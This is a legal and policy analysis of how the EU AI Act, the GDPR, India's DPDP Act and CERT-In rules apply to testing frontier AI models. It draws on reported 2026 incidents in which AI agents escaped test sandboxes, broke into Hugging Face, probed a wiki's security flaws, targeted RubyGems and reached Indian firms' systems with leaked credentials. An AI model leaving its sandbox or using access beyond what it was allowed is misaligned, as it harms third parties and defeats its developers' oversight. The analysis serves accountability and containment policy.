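A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and went public on 21 July, so the Commission must have heard within about a day. That is well within the Code's five-day deadline, if an informal briefing counts as a first report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the intrusion, but does not give the date of the formal report.

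Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki incident. In an article about the wiki, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirming that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it. He declined to say when it had arrived. Euractiv reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier may have meant the report about Hugging Face, or Euractiv may not have counted an informal or late report.

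Hennis (2026) argues in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the wiki incident fell below the AI Act's threshold for a serious incident. That seems right on the known facts. Researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to the agents. This was a considerable nuisance for the moderator, but the site's owner could delete the pages. ABC Color reports that some agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site, but a failed attempt does not "lead to" a listed harm, however dangerous the behaviour.

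A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Independent researchers had said the week before that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI accepted that its agents had used the registry, but said they did so for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

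Euractiv's headline describes this as a failure to make a report required by EU rules, but Euractiv acknowledges in the article that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be. It suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" narrowly. If OpenAI's account is correct, no report was due, because retrieving public information causes none of the listed harms. If the researchers are right, whether a report was due depends on whether the exploit worked, what it damaged, which model the agents used, and whether that model was already on the market.

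The Commission had warned developers earlier in September to take incident reporting seriously. OpenAI then announced an internal framework for reporting misaligned behaviour faster, two days before Euractiv's article. If a company decides for itself which incidents are serious, the AI Office may still have to rely on outside researchers to learn about the rest. The Scientific Panel, the Act's independent advisers, raised a similar concern in October, warning that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

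### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to act through the AI Office under three articles. Under Article 91 it can request documents and information from a provider. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it received is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to comply with certain duties, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be a serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

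*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the European Commission quite strong powers to evaluate models. The Commission can ask for access to a model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This access can match that of the provider's own employees, so it could include a version of the model with relaxed safeguards. The provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

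When the Commission chooses experts, the regulation also requires it to consider whether they have had a contract with the provider in at least the previous 12 months. This may rule out some of the firms with the most experience of testing frontier models. Experts must protect confidential information, but the regulation has no rule on keeping the model inside the test environment. An official evaluation of hacking ability, with safeguards off and logs disabled, could therefore raise the same containment problem as a company's own evaluation.

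The Commission can use these powers before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures at that stage, including keeping a model off the market, if it makes an initial finding that the provider has infringed the Act. Barry Scannell told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models, which seems to conflict with this regulation.

Article 101 adds fines for providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The 7 per cent figure in some news reports applies to other violations, such as the use of prohibited systems. A provider can also be fined for ignoring a request for information, giving misleading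 answers or refusing access to a model.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, judging by how GDPR enforcement began. He thinks an order to stop using a system until the company can prove compliance might hurt more than a single fine.

The AI Office's powers are of little use if it never learns of a problem. According to Help Net Security, the Commission's public complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build their own systems on another provider's model can complain about that provider, but a company whose servers are attacked by an escaped agent has no such right unless it is also one of those customers. Engineers and contractors can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool, and they may be the AI Office's only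 source of information about a test that stays inside the company.

### Whether the powers reach back before August 2026

The incidents at Hugging Face, DseWiki and RubyGems all happened before 2 August 2026. The duties in Article 55 had applied for almost a year by then, but the fines did not yet apply. The implementing regulation does not say whether the Commission can use its new powers for earlier conduct.

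According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which reproduces the regulation, the Commission can fine a provider within five years of the conduct, or of its end if it was continuous or repeated. A request for information restarts the five years, though the total normally cannot exceed ten. These time limits don't give the Commission the power to punish conduct from a time when no fine was available.

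Information requests and evaluations are the easiest powers to defend, because they are not punishments and the Commission may need to know what happened in July to judge whether a provider manages its risks properly now. Fines for the July intrusion itself are doubtful. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and EU courts have applied that principle to competition fines, which resemble these. The Commission could argue that the provider was already breaking a binding duty, but Article 101, which authorises the fines, did not yet apply.

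A provider could still be fined for conduct after 2 August, even if that conduct relates to an earlier event. Suppose a provider's agents caused a serious incident in May and the provider learned of it in September. Its failure to report would then have taken place in September, when Article 101 applied. The same reasoning could apply to weak containment that continued into August, or to a false answer to a request sent in October. A failure to report the RubyGems incident may therefore be more exposed to a fine than a failure to report the Hugging Face incident, although the RubyGems incident appears much less grave.

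### What the Commission has done so far

Regnier confirmed on 1 September that the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 providers in late August. The Commission did not name them. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, says that the providers included Chinese companies and that a request does not imply a violation. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

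On 9 October, Virkkunen addressed a special meeting of the Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission, the meeting covered loss-of-control incidents, the ability to monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. Punto Informatico reports that she referred there to incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. Constantin reports that she said the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A regulator was therefore asking directly about containment, although neither Article 55 nor the Code sets an explicit standard for it.

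The panel can vote by simple majority to send the Commission an alert about a model, which allows the AI Office to request information, evaluate the model and ask for measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The published accounts of the October meeting do not mention an alert.

In an interview with Reuters the same day, Virkkunen repeated that the Act covers the whole lifecycle of a model and said she was assessing the companies' replies, according to Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*. Five days later, at a summit in Dublin, she said the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and that its requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. She did not name any company, but Euronews reported that day that OpenAI and Anthropic had received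 requests after the AI Office found that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient.

Fischer and Presta still described the OpenAI investigation as open on 30 November. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, formal proceedings were planned but had not begun as of December. None of these accounts mentions a finding of infringement, a fine or a restriction on a model.

### What market restriction can do about an unreleased model

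A market restriction under Article 93 would not stop a developer from testing a model that has no customers. Article 92 is also limited, because it covers evaluations of general-purpose AI models, and a prototype used only for research and development may not count as one under the Act.

The Commission has some ways around this. If the prototype shares a pre-training run with a released model, the Commission's guidelines treat them as one model, so it could restrict the released version. It can also question a provider about its released models and, through them, examine the provider's shared test infrastructure and response to alerts. A fine would be based on the whole company's turnover, including income from products unrelated to the test.

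The Commission would find it much harder to justify restricting a safe product to punish careless work on a separate prototype. Its power applies to a particular model, so it would have to connect the infringement or risk to the model it wants to restrict. The threat of losing the European market may still persuade a company to cooperate, but companies that never sell in the EU don't face that threat.

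### The two escaped-test situations

When an unreleased model escapes, the developer has to report it only if one of the listed harms follows and the Act already covers the model, which is disputed. A signatory of the Code would still be sensible to report a serious breach, because reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing and concealing the incident would damage its standing with the AI Office. If the developer doesn't report the escape, the AI Office may have to rely on the victim, a researcher or a whistleblower to learn of it.

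When a released model escapes from a test with its safeguards relaxed, its status is already settled, but the developer must still establish whether the incident caused a listed harm. Under the Code, it must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. For an escape after 2 August 2026, the AI Office could use all its powers, including fines. Withdrawing the product may not be the best response, because customers have a version with protections that the tested one lacked. An order to secure the test environment would address the cause more directly, provided that an evaluation had first shown a serious systemic risk.

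## How far the GDPR reaches into testing

The GDPR applies to any test that involves processing personal data and meets the law's territorial rules, whether or not the model has been released. By contrast, keeping a model unreleased can put it outside much of the AI Act.

### Why testing is not exempt

Article 2 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers all processing of personal data by automated means. It excludes activities beyond the scope of EU law, the member states' foreign and security policy, individuals' purely personal or household activities, and authorities' work to prevent or prosecute crime. It has no exclusion for companies that research, develop or test a product.

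Article 4 of the GDPR defines processing broadly enough to cover testing. In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras*, a 2023 Lithuanian case about a COVID-19 app, the EU's Court of Justice held that using personal data to test an app is processing, unless the data is anonymous or describes invented people. Nothing in that reasoning is specific to phone apps, so it should also apply to AI evaluations.

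### When the GDPR applies to a developer outside the EU

If a US developer has an office or subsidiary in the EU, Article 3(1) applies the GDPR to processing "in the context of the activities" of that establishment, even if the servers are in California and the people in the data live outside the EU.

It is harder to tell whether the test has enough to do with the European office. In *Google Spain* (2014), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, the Court of Justice found a sufficient link between a search engine run from the United States and a Spanish subsidiary that sold advertising for it. By the same reasoning, an Irish subsidiary that sells chatbot subscriptions could bring tests of that chatbot run in the United States under the GDPR. The link is weaker for a research prototype that nobody sells. This matters in practice because most American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters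 in Ireland, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

Under Article 3(2), the GDPR applies to a developer with no establishment in the EU if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people there, even free of charge, or to monitoring their behaviour there. A Texas start-up that evaluates its next chatbot on conversations with its users in France would struggle to argue that the evaluation is unrelated to the service it offers them. If it had no users in the EU and only copied some web pages about people in France into a test, the GDPR would apply only if this amounted to monitoring their behaviour, which is doubtful for a single copy.

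Harm in the EU is not enough to make the GDPR apply under either paragraph. An agent that steals a German's password is neither offering her a service nor, in any ordinary sense, monitoring her behaviour. If the agent's developer has no establishment in the EU, the GDPR may not apply to the developer at all.

### Where personal data enters an evaluation

Personal data can enter an evaluation at several points, some of which the developer may not have planned.

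| Part of the evaluation | How personal data can get in |
|---|---|
| Test set | The developer copies real emails, documents or customer records into the tasks |
| User conversations | Evaluators replay real chats to see how a new model responds |
| Web pages | An agent retrieves pages about real people, live or from a saved copy of the web |
| Outputs | The model writes something about a real person, whether true or false |
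| Logs | The record of a run keeps whatever the prompts, pages and outputs contained |
| The model | Its parameters may retain information about people in the training data |

Replacing names with codes does not necessarily take a test set outside the GDPR. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the Court of Justice ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, under which the same coded data can be personal for one organisation but not for another. It remains personal for the company that can reverse the coding and for its processors, the contractors that handle data on its behalf. It may not be personal for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. A testing firm that works on a developer's instructions would therefore still be handling personal data, while an outside institute that designs and runs its own study might not be.

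### Whether the model itself contains personal data

Language models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, even though they do not store it as a list of records. In September 2024, the Irish data-protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such models are not always anonymous and that authorities must assess each one.

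A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone will extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. Authorities must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. If a model is not anonymous, a developer may be processing personal data just by storing and running the model, even when all the test material is invented.

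The EDPB accepts that authorities may reach different conclusions about an internal model that only employees can use and a public model that an unknown number of people can attack in unknown ways. But authorities should also consider outsiders who gain unintended access. A developer with a record of security failures in its test environment would find it harder to rely on restricted access.

A filter that blocks personal details in a model's outputs makes them harder to obtain through queries, but doesn't protect them from someone with direct access to the parameters. If a developer relies on such filters to claim that its model is anonymous, the claim may fail for a test version without them, even if it holds for the public version.

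Testing also provides evidence for the claim. Authorities should look at whether the developer has tried known attacks, such as making the model repeat its training data or working out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Passing these tests shows only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. The GDPR therefore gives developers a reason to test their models adversarially for privacy, but not for hacking ability.

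The opinion guides the authorities and does not bind the courts. It also leaves out several subjects that matter for testing, including sensitive data, impact assessments and data protection by design.

### Finding a lawful purpose and basis

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company must collect personal data for a specified purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Suppose a company stored its customers' chats to provide its service and now wants to use 10,000 of those chats to test whether a new model can write convincing scam messages. Unless it told customers about such testing, it must show that the new use is compatible with the original purpose.

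The Court of Justice considered a test database in *Digi* (2022). A Hungarian telecoms company had copied customer data into the database after a technical fault, and a hacker later accessed it. The court accepted that testing and correcting errors could be compatible with the company's original purpose in collecting the data, but held that the company could not keep the copy longer than the tests required. The ruling only partly helps an AI developer, because Digi's customers had an interest in a service that worked, but customers have no comparable interest in a scam test on their own messages.

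Data minimisation also limits what personal data a company may use in tests. The EDPB considers personal data unnecessary if the developer can achieve its purpose without it, for example with synthetic data. Many hacking tests work equally well with invented companies and accounts. Real data is easier to justify when the test concerns real people, such as one that checks whether the model reveals private details from its training data.

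The processing also needs a legal basis. For a test, the developer would probably rely on "legitimate interest", which has three conditions:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly defined and real. The EDPB gives fraud detection and better threat detection as examples, and measuring a model's ability to help criminals is similar.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest, with no less intrusive way to achieve it.
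3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh it.

The third condition is the hardest for the scam test to meet. People's reasonable expectations count heavily, and customers who asked a chatbot for help with a letter are unlikely to expect the company to feed that letter to a model that imitates fraudsters. The severity of the possible harm and the security of the data also count, so a poorly secured sandbox weakens the legal basis. People have a right to object, but they can hardly use it if the company never tells them about the test.

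Sensitive data is a more serious obstacle. Article 9 prohibits processing data about matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation unless one of a few exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. The EDPB cites a Court of Justice ruling that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that point, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Among 10,000 chats, someone will almost certainly have mentioned an illness. A developer that wants to test on real conversations therefore needs either a reliable way to remove sensitive data or an exception that covers it.

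### Designing, assessing and securing a test

Article 25 of the GDPR requires the controller to build data protection into its processing from the planning stage. For a test, this could mean replacing names before anyone copies the data, limiting who can read it and setting a deletion date.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Prystai's *DPIA considerations for dual-role AI providers* says the authorities' guidelines generally call for one when the processing meets at least two risk criteria. These include sensitive data, large-scale processing and the innovative use of technology, so an evaluation on thousands of real chats would probably qualify. One assessment can cover several similar operations, and Prystai recommends repeating audits when the model or its use changes. The GDPR's closest equivalent to telling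 a regulator about a dangerous test in advance is Article 36, which requires the company to consult the authority before starting if the assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. It therefore requires a form of containment when a sandbox contains real emails, because the developer must take reasonable steps to stop them from leaking, whether through a hacker, an employee or the model under test.

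The duty also covers personal data stored elsewhere on the developer's network. In July, according to Mondaq, OpenAI's agents moved through the company's internal research systems before they reached the internet. If those systems had held users' data, OpenAI would have had to protect that data from its own agents, even though the benchmark contained none.

### Why protecting data is different from containing a model

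All of these duties depend on the personal data that a developer processes. If a weak model with no network access sorts 50,000 real customer emails, the test needs a legal basis, strong security and probably an impact assessment. A test in which a highly capable agent attacks invented targets from a poorly isolated sandbox is far more dangerous to other companies, but it may need none of these for its test material. Prystai makes the same point about impact assessments, which a company must carry out because of a processing operation, not because of the technology.

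A regulator could try to extend the duties in Articles 32 and 35 to people whose data is not in the test. Both articles refer to risks to "natural persons", which is not limited to people in the developer's dataset. If a test already involves some personal data, an assessment could arguably have to consider people whose data an escaped agent might take. After the 2026 incidents, a developer could not easily dismiss that risk. But the risk must come from the processing under assessment, and a break-in at another company usually results from the agent's abilities and a weak sandbox, not from the personal data in the test. Even on the wider reading, a developer could avoid the duties by using only invented data.

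The GDPR could therefore lead a developer to make a hacking test less intrusive on privacy without making it safer for other people's computers. That is sensible for a data-protection law, but it leaves containment mostly to other rules.

### What the research provisions allow

The GDPR treats scientific research more favourably than other uses of personal data. Article 5 presumes that reusing data for research is compatible with the original purpose, and EU or national law can allow exceptions to some of people's rights over their data. In return, Article 89 requires safeguards, especially data minimisation and, where possible, pseudonymisation. Unlike the AI Act's exclusion for science, these provisions do not exempt research from the GDPR as a whole, so it still needs a legal basis for using personal data and adequate security.

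It is unclear whether a frontier developer's tests count as scientific research. Recital 159 interprets the term broadly to include technological development and privately funded work, which favours the developer. A negotiating paper from the presidency of the Council of the EU proposes a more demanding definition that draws on recent EDPB guidelines. Its criteria are autonomy and independence, a contribution to the public interest, the development of scientific knowledge and the use of a method.

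A careful study of whether models deceive their users, published with its methods, could meet these criteria. A routine check that decides whether a product can launch would be hard to present as independent. Most internal evaluations probably fall between the two, so a developer that relies on the research provisions should be ready to explain how each test qualifies.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

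The rules on legal basis and sensitive data may soon change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital law. The data protection part is separate from the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026, and is not yet law itself. The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks could not begin until the European Parliament had also adopted a position, which it had not done by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

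The proposal with the most direct effect on testing would let companies rely on legitimate interest when they need personal data to develop or operate AI. According to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*, the Commission proposed this as a new Article 88c. The Council moved the idea into a recital in May, then returned it to the articles in September as Article 88 bis. Neither "development" nor "operation" has a definition, but testing before release would most naturally count as development.

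Critics in the privacy group noyb say this would give companies a presumed interest that overrides people's rights, The Paypers reports. European Law Blog offers a narrower and more convincing reading, in which the presumption would formally cover only the first condition, that the interest is legitimate. The developer would still have to show that the processing is necessary and fair to the people concerned. The blog also raises the concern that settling the first condition in advance for all AI would influence how authorities judge the other two.

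Industry groups made the opposite complaint in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), arguing that a recital alone on legitimate interest would give businesses too little certainty and lead to different interpretations across member states.

The Council would also create an exception for small amounts of sensitive data left over in AI datasets. According to European Law Blog, a recital excludes from this exception data that people provide to an AI system, or that the system directly acquires, during deployment. The exception might therefore cover an evaluation on scraped web pages but not one on customers' chats.

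White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data. It rejected the Commission's narrower version, which the European Data Protection Supervisor had also opposed. A new Article 25a would explain when coded data is personal. The Paypers reports noyb's view that this would narrow the definition in practice, because identifiers such as user IDs could more often fall outside the law. If noyb is right, developers could more easily send coded conversations to independent testers.

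### Evidence on how the GDPR affects frontier developers

The best evidence of the GDPR's practical effect on these companies is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared release dates in the EU and the UK with those in the United States and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

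Companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of the releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. Data protection appeared to be the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused delays, but its rules on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period.

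The UK's data-protection law is very similar to the GDPR, but delays were more common in the EU. GovAI suggests that stricter enforcement and slower clarification of the rules explain the difference. If so, how authorities apply the GDPR may matter as much as its text. Delays became less common over time, and the researchers found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

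The researchers call this attribution tentative, and their report has not gone through formal peer review. They relied on public sources, in which companies may prefer to blame a regulator for a delay that had several causes. Some press coverage stated the conclusion more firmly than the study did. Figueiredo (2026) gave it without qualification in the headline, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that regulation, "primarily the GDPR", had led companies to delay or withhold models.

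The study also measures releases, not tests. It shows that data-protection law can affect when Europeans get a model, but it doesn't show whether developers ran fewer evaluations, used less personal data in them or contained them better. A company that holds a model back from Europe can keep testing it in the United States.

### What the victim of an escaped test must report

When an agent breaks into another organisation and reaches personal data, the breached organisation has the clearest duties. Article 33 requires it, as controller, to report the breach to its data-protection authority promptly, if possible within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. According to Mondaq, this period runs even while the organisation is still investigating, so it can report in stages. Article 34 also requires it to tell the people affected if the risk to them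 is high.

The victim is also responsible for its own security under Article 32, so Hugging Face could face questions about how it processed uploaded datasets, even though OpenAI's agents caused the breach. Some of its customers' private datasets may also contain personal data that it only stores for them. Hugging Face would be a processor for that data and would have to inform the customers so that they could make their own reports. These duties apply only if the GDPR covers Hugging Face, an American company, for the data in question.

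The Council's position on the Digital Omnibus would reduce this duty. According to Lewis Silkin, a controller would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. An incident in which an agent briefly saw a few search records might then go unreported, and the authorities would lose a source of information about tests that escape their intended environment.

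### Whether the developer becomes the controller

The developer's duties are much less certain. If it is not a controller of the data its agent took, it has no duty under Article 33 to notify the authorities, and nothing in the GDPR requires it to warn the victim. Yet the developer may be the only one who can find out who was behind the attack.

The controller is whoever decides why and how personal data is processed. It can be argued that the developer qualifies because it set the goal and supplied the model, the tools and the computing power. OpenAI's agents, for example, took data in order to pass OpenAI's test. *Google Spain* offers some support. The Court of Justice held that Google was the controller of personal data its software had collected automatically, even though nobody at Google had chosen those pages for the personal data in them. There is also no other candidate for controller.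 As Mondaq notes in discussing civil liability, an AI agent is not a legal person, so responsibility has to lie with the people or organisations around it. If the developer is not the controller, nobody is responsible under the GDPR for the copies the agent holds.

The developer can reply that Google built its software to collect web pages, whereas OpenAI tried to keep its agents off the internet and limited them to one specified weakness. Nobody at OpenAI chose attacking Hugging Face as a purpose or a means. When an employee steals data for personal reasons, the controller is normally the employee, not the employer. The Lithuanian case also helps the developer. The court held that a body that commissions an app can be a controller without processing any data itself, but not if it expressly objected beforehand to the app's release and the resulting processing. A clear ban on leaving the sandbox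 resembles such an objection.

That comparison is imperfect, because the Lithuanian body objected to what a separate company might do, while OpenAI was running its own software on its own machines. The comparison with an employee who steals is also imperfect, because the agents had no purpose of their own and were still working on their assigned test. On balance, the case for treating the developer as controller is somewhat stronger when the agent takes data to complete its task. No court appears to have decided the point, and an accident arguably involves no decision about purposes.

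The definition of a controller depends on who decides why and how personal data is processed, not on who is at fault, so carelessness does not settle whether OpenAI was one. The warnings OpenAI received in May and June would matter more for a penalty, because the court in the Lithuanian case also held that authorities can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement.

Once the developer's staff discover the data, they decide whether to keep, examine, share or delete it, which makes the company a controller in the ordinary way. The company can probably rely on legitimate interests to investigate the incident and warn the victim, but it could not rely on them to train its next model on the data.

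If the developer was already the controller when its agent took the data, it almost certainly infringed the GDPR, because an interest must be lawful to count as legitimate. It could also have its own breach to report. In July, agents placed some of the private data they had taken in public repositories. If that included personal data, OpenAI would have exposed it a second time, and its own 72-hour reporting deadline would have started running when it found out. The GDPR would also apply only if there were a territorial link, which for a company like OpenAI would depend mainly on how closely the test was connected with its European business.

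### The four test situations

The GDPR has little to apply to when a developer tests an unreleased model in a sealed environment on made-up data. The model may still hold personal data from its training or write about real people, and the developer must protect any user data the agents could reach from the sandbox. None of this requires the developer to contain the model to protect other companies.

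The GDPR is most demanding when a sealed sandbox holds real people's data. If the processing falls within the GDPR's territorial scope, the developer needs a compatible purpose, a legal basis, a way to deal with sensitive data, adequate security and probably an impact assessment. To use genuine emails in a fraud test, for example, the developer would first have to explain why invented ones were not good enough.

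If an unreleased model escapes and reaches personal data, the organisation holding that data has the same duties as it would if the model had been released, provided the GDPR covers that organisation. The developer's duties depend on whether it counts as a controller. If the model is a prototype with no users, the developer can also more easily argue that the test was unrelated to its European business.

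The same questions arise when a released model escapes during a test with its safeguards relaxed, but the territorial link is easier to establish if the test concerned a product that Europeans use. Relaxing the safeguards does not itself breach the GDPR, but it would count against the developer if the test involved personal data that those safeguards had helped to keep secure.

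## How far India's DPDP Act reaches into testing

Like the GDPR, India's DPDP Act has no general exclusion for testing. It will cover many evaluations that use personal data once its main duties start in May 2027, though some developers may be able to use its research exemption. For now, the most important Indian rules after an escaped test come from CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team.

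### When the duties begin

Parliament of India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) and its implementing *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) take effect in stages. Khurana and Khurana's *Meity Notifies Rules Operationalising The DPDP Framework In India* (2026) explains that the definitions and the provisions on the Data Protection Board, the new regulator, took effect in November 2025. Rule 4, which covers companies that manage people's consents for them, starts a year later. The rules that matter most for testing, including those on security, breaches and research, start after eighteen months, on 13 or 14 May 2027.

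That date does not seem to have moved. In January 2026, India's IT ministry proposed bringing it forward to 13 November 2026. Mondaq describes this first as a general change and later as one for "significant data fiduciaries", the organisations that the government selects for extra duties. But on 19 November 2026, six days after the proposed date, the law firm Majmudar & Partners' note *India's New Privacy Regime* (2026) still gave 14 May 2027. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) describes a government order that clarifies other points, namely data audits and consent for children and people with disabilities.

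India's older data-protection rules, the SPDI Rules of 2011, remain in force until May 2027, according to Majmudar & Partners. They cover sensitive data such as passwords, health records and bank details. A company in India that negligently fails to protect such data may have to compensate people who suffer a loss. The rules could therefore matter to an Indian company if an agent takes its customers' passwords, but they offer little recourse against a foreign developer that runs its tests abroad.

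### The agents that reached Indian systems

On 15 October 2026, CERT-In published an advisory about AI agents and rated it critical. According to CERT-In's *Advisories*, AI developers had told the agency that their models reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation on the internet. The agents read business records, including personal data. They got in with credentials they found in public code repositories and configuration files, and through cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), a Reuters report, calls the advisory India's first official account of such incidents.

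The advisory does not name the developers or the victims. In The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents*, a senior official says that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that most of the incidents affected IT services and finance companies. One agent, doing research with information from an American company, reached sensitive data at a company in Noida, near Delhi, that had once done back-office work for the American company. In another case, agents obtained passwords that an Indian company had stored in plain text.

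None of the organisations had noticed the intrusions. CERT-In's preliminary assessment was that the damage was fairly limited because the developers gave warning in time. But the agency could assess only the cases developers had found and chosen to disclose, so there may be others. The agents appear to have had permission to use the internet. If so, these incidents resemble the one at DseWiki more than the July break-out.

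CERT-In's advice to developers is more specific about containment than the EU's Code of Practice. According to The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*, developers should let agents connect only to the systems a task requires, and enforce this with network controls as well as instructions. A run should stop automatically if the agent reaches a third party's system or uses an unauthorised credential, and an independent human operator should also be able to stop it. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* adds that developers should use synthetic credentials, monitor agents in real time, and promptly notify CERT-In and any organisation whose systems an agent touches.

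These are recommendations, and a developer does not break the law merely by ignoring them. The law firm JSA (2026) explains that CERT-In can issue both advisories and directions under section 70B of the Information Technology Act. Directions are binding (Chambers, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026), and disobeying one is an offence.

CERT-In's 2022 directions require organisations to report listed types of cyber incident within six hours of noticing them. An Indian company that learns from OpenAI that an agent has entered its systems therefore has little time to report it. It is less clear whether a foreign developer must report what its own agent did. NDTV describes the duty as applying to Indian entities, and CERT-In called the developers' disclosures voluntary, which suggests that CERT-In did not think the law required them.

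On 4 November, CERT-In also issued guidelines for security audits of AI systems. They sort systems into four risk levels, partly by how autonomous a system is and whether people could reverse the damage it causes. Under the guidelines, organisations should keep security logs for at least 180 days and be able to trace changes to training data, prompts and model settings throughout a system's life.

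The Indian Express presents these measures as requirements, but Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026) uses the softer "calls for" in its headline. The six-hour deadline has the firmest legal basis because it builds on the 2022 directions. The guidelines concern systems that companies and government agencies deploy, so they probably do not cover a prototype that a developer is only testing.

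### Which tests the Act will cover

The DPDP Act defines processing as any wholly or partly automated operation on digital personal data, which is almost as broad as the GDPR's definition. Running customers' emails through a model and opening a customer record both count. A data fiduciary is whoever decides the purpose and means of processing, alone or with others, according to the definition reproduced in Commercial Law Publishers' *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*. If a contractor runs a test on the developer's behalf, the developer remains responsible for the data.

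Section 3 applies the Act to processing in India and to processing abroad in connection with offering goods or services to people in India. If a US developer tests its next chatbot on conversations with its Indian users, the Act probably applies, because the test helps improve a service the company offers them. The Act would not cover a test in California of a prototype unconnected to any service offered in India, even if the test data included some Indians' emails.

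The Act covers a test in Bengaluru wherever the developer is based. But section 17 relaxes the rules for outsourcing, so most duties do not apply if an Indian contractor tests a model for an American company using only the data of people outside India. The contractor still has to protect the data.

The Act does not specify where processing takes place when a command from one country runs on a computer in another. This matters if a test escapes and, for example, an agent running in California opens a customer file on a server in Noida. One can argue that the retrieval takes place in India, so the Act applies even if the test is unrelated to any Indian service. The developer could reply that it processed the data only on its own machines abroad. The argument for applying the Act is stronger if the agent runs code on the Indian server than if it only downloads a file.

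The Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone has published under a legal duty. It gives the example of a woman who reveals personal data while blogging her views on social media. A developer could therefore build a test set from people's own public posts without needing their consent under the Act.

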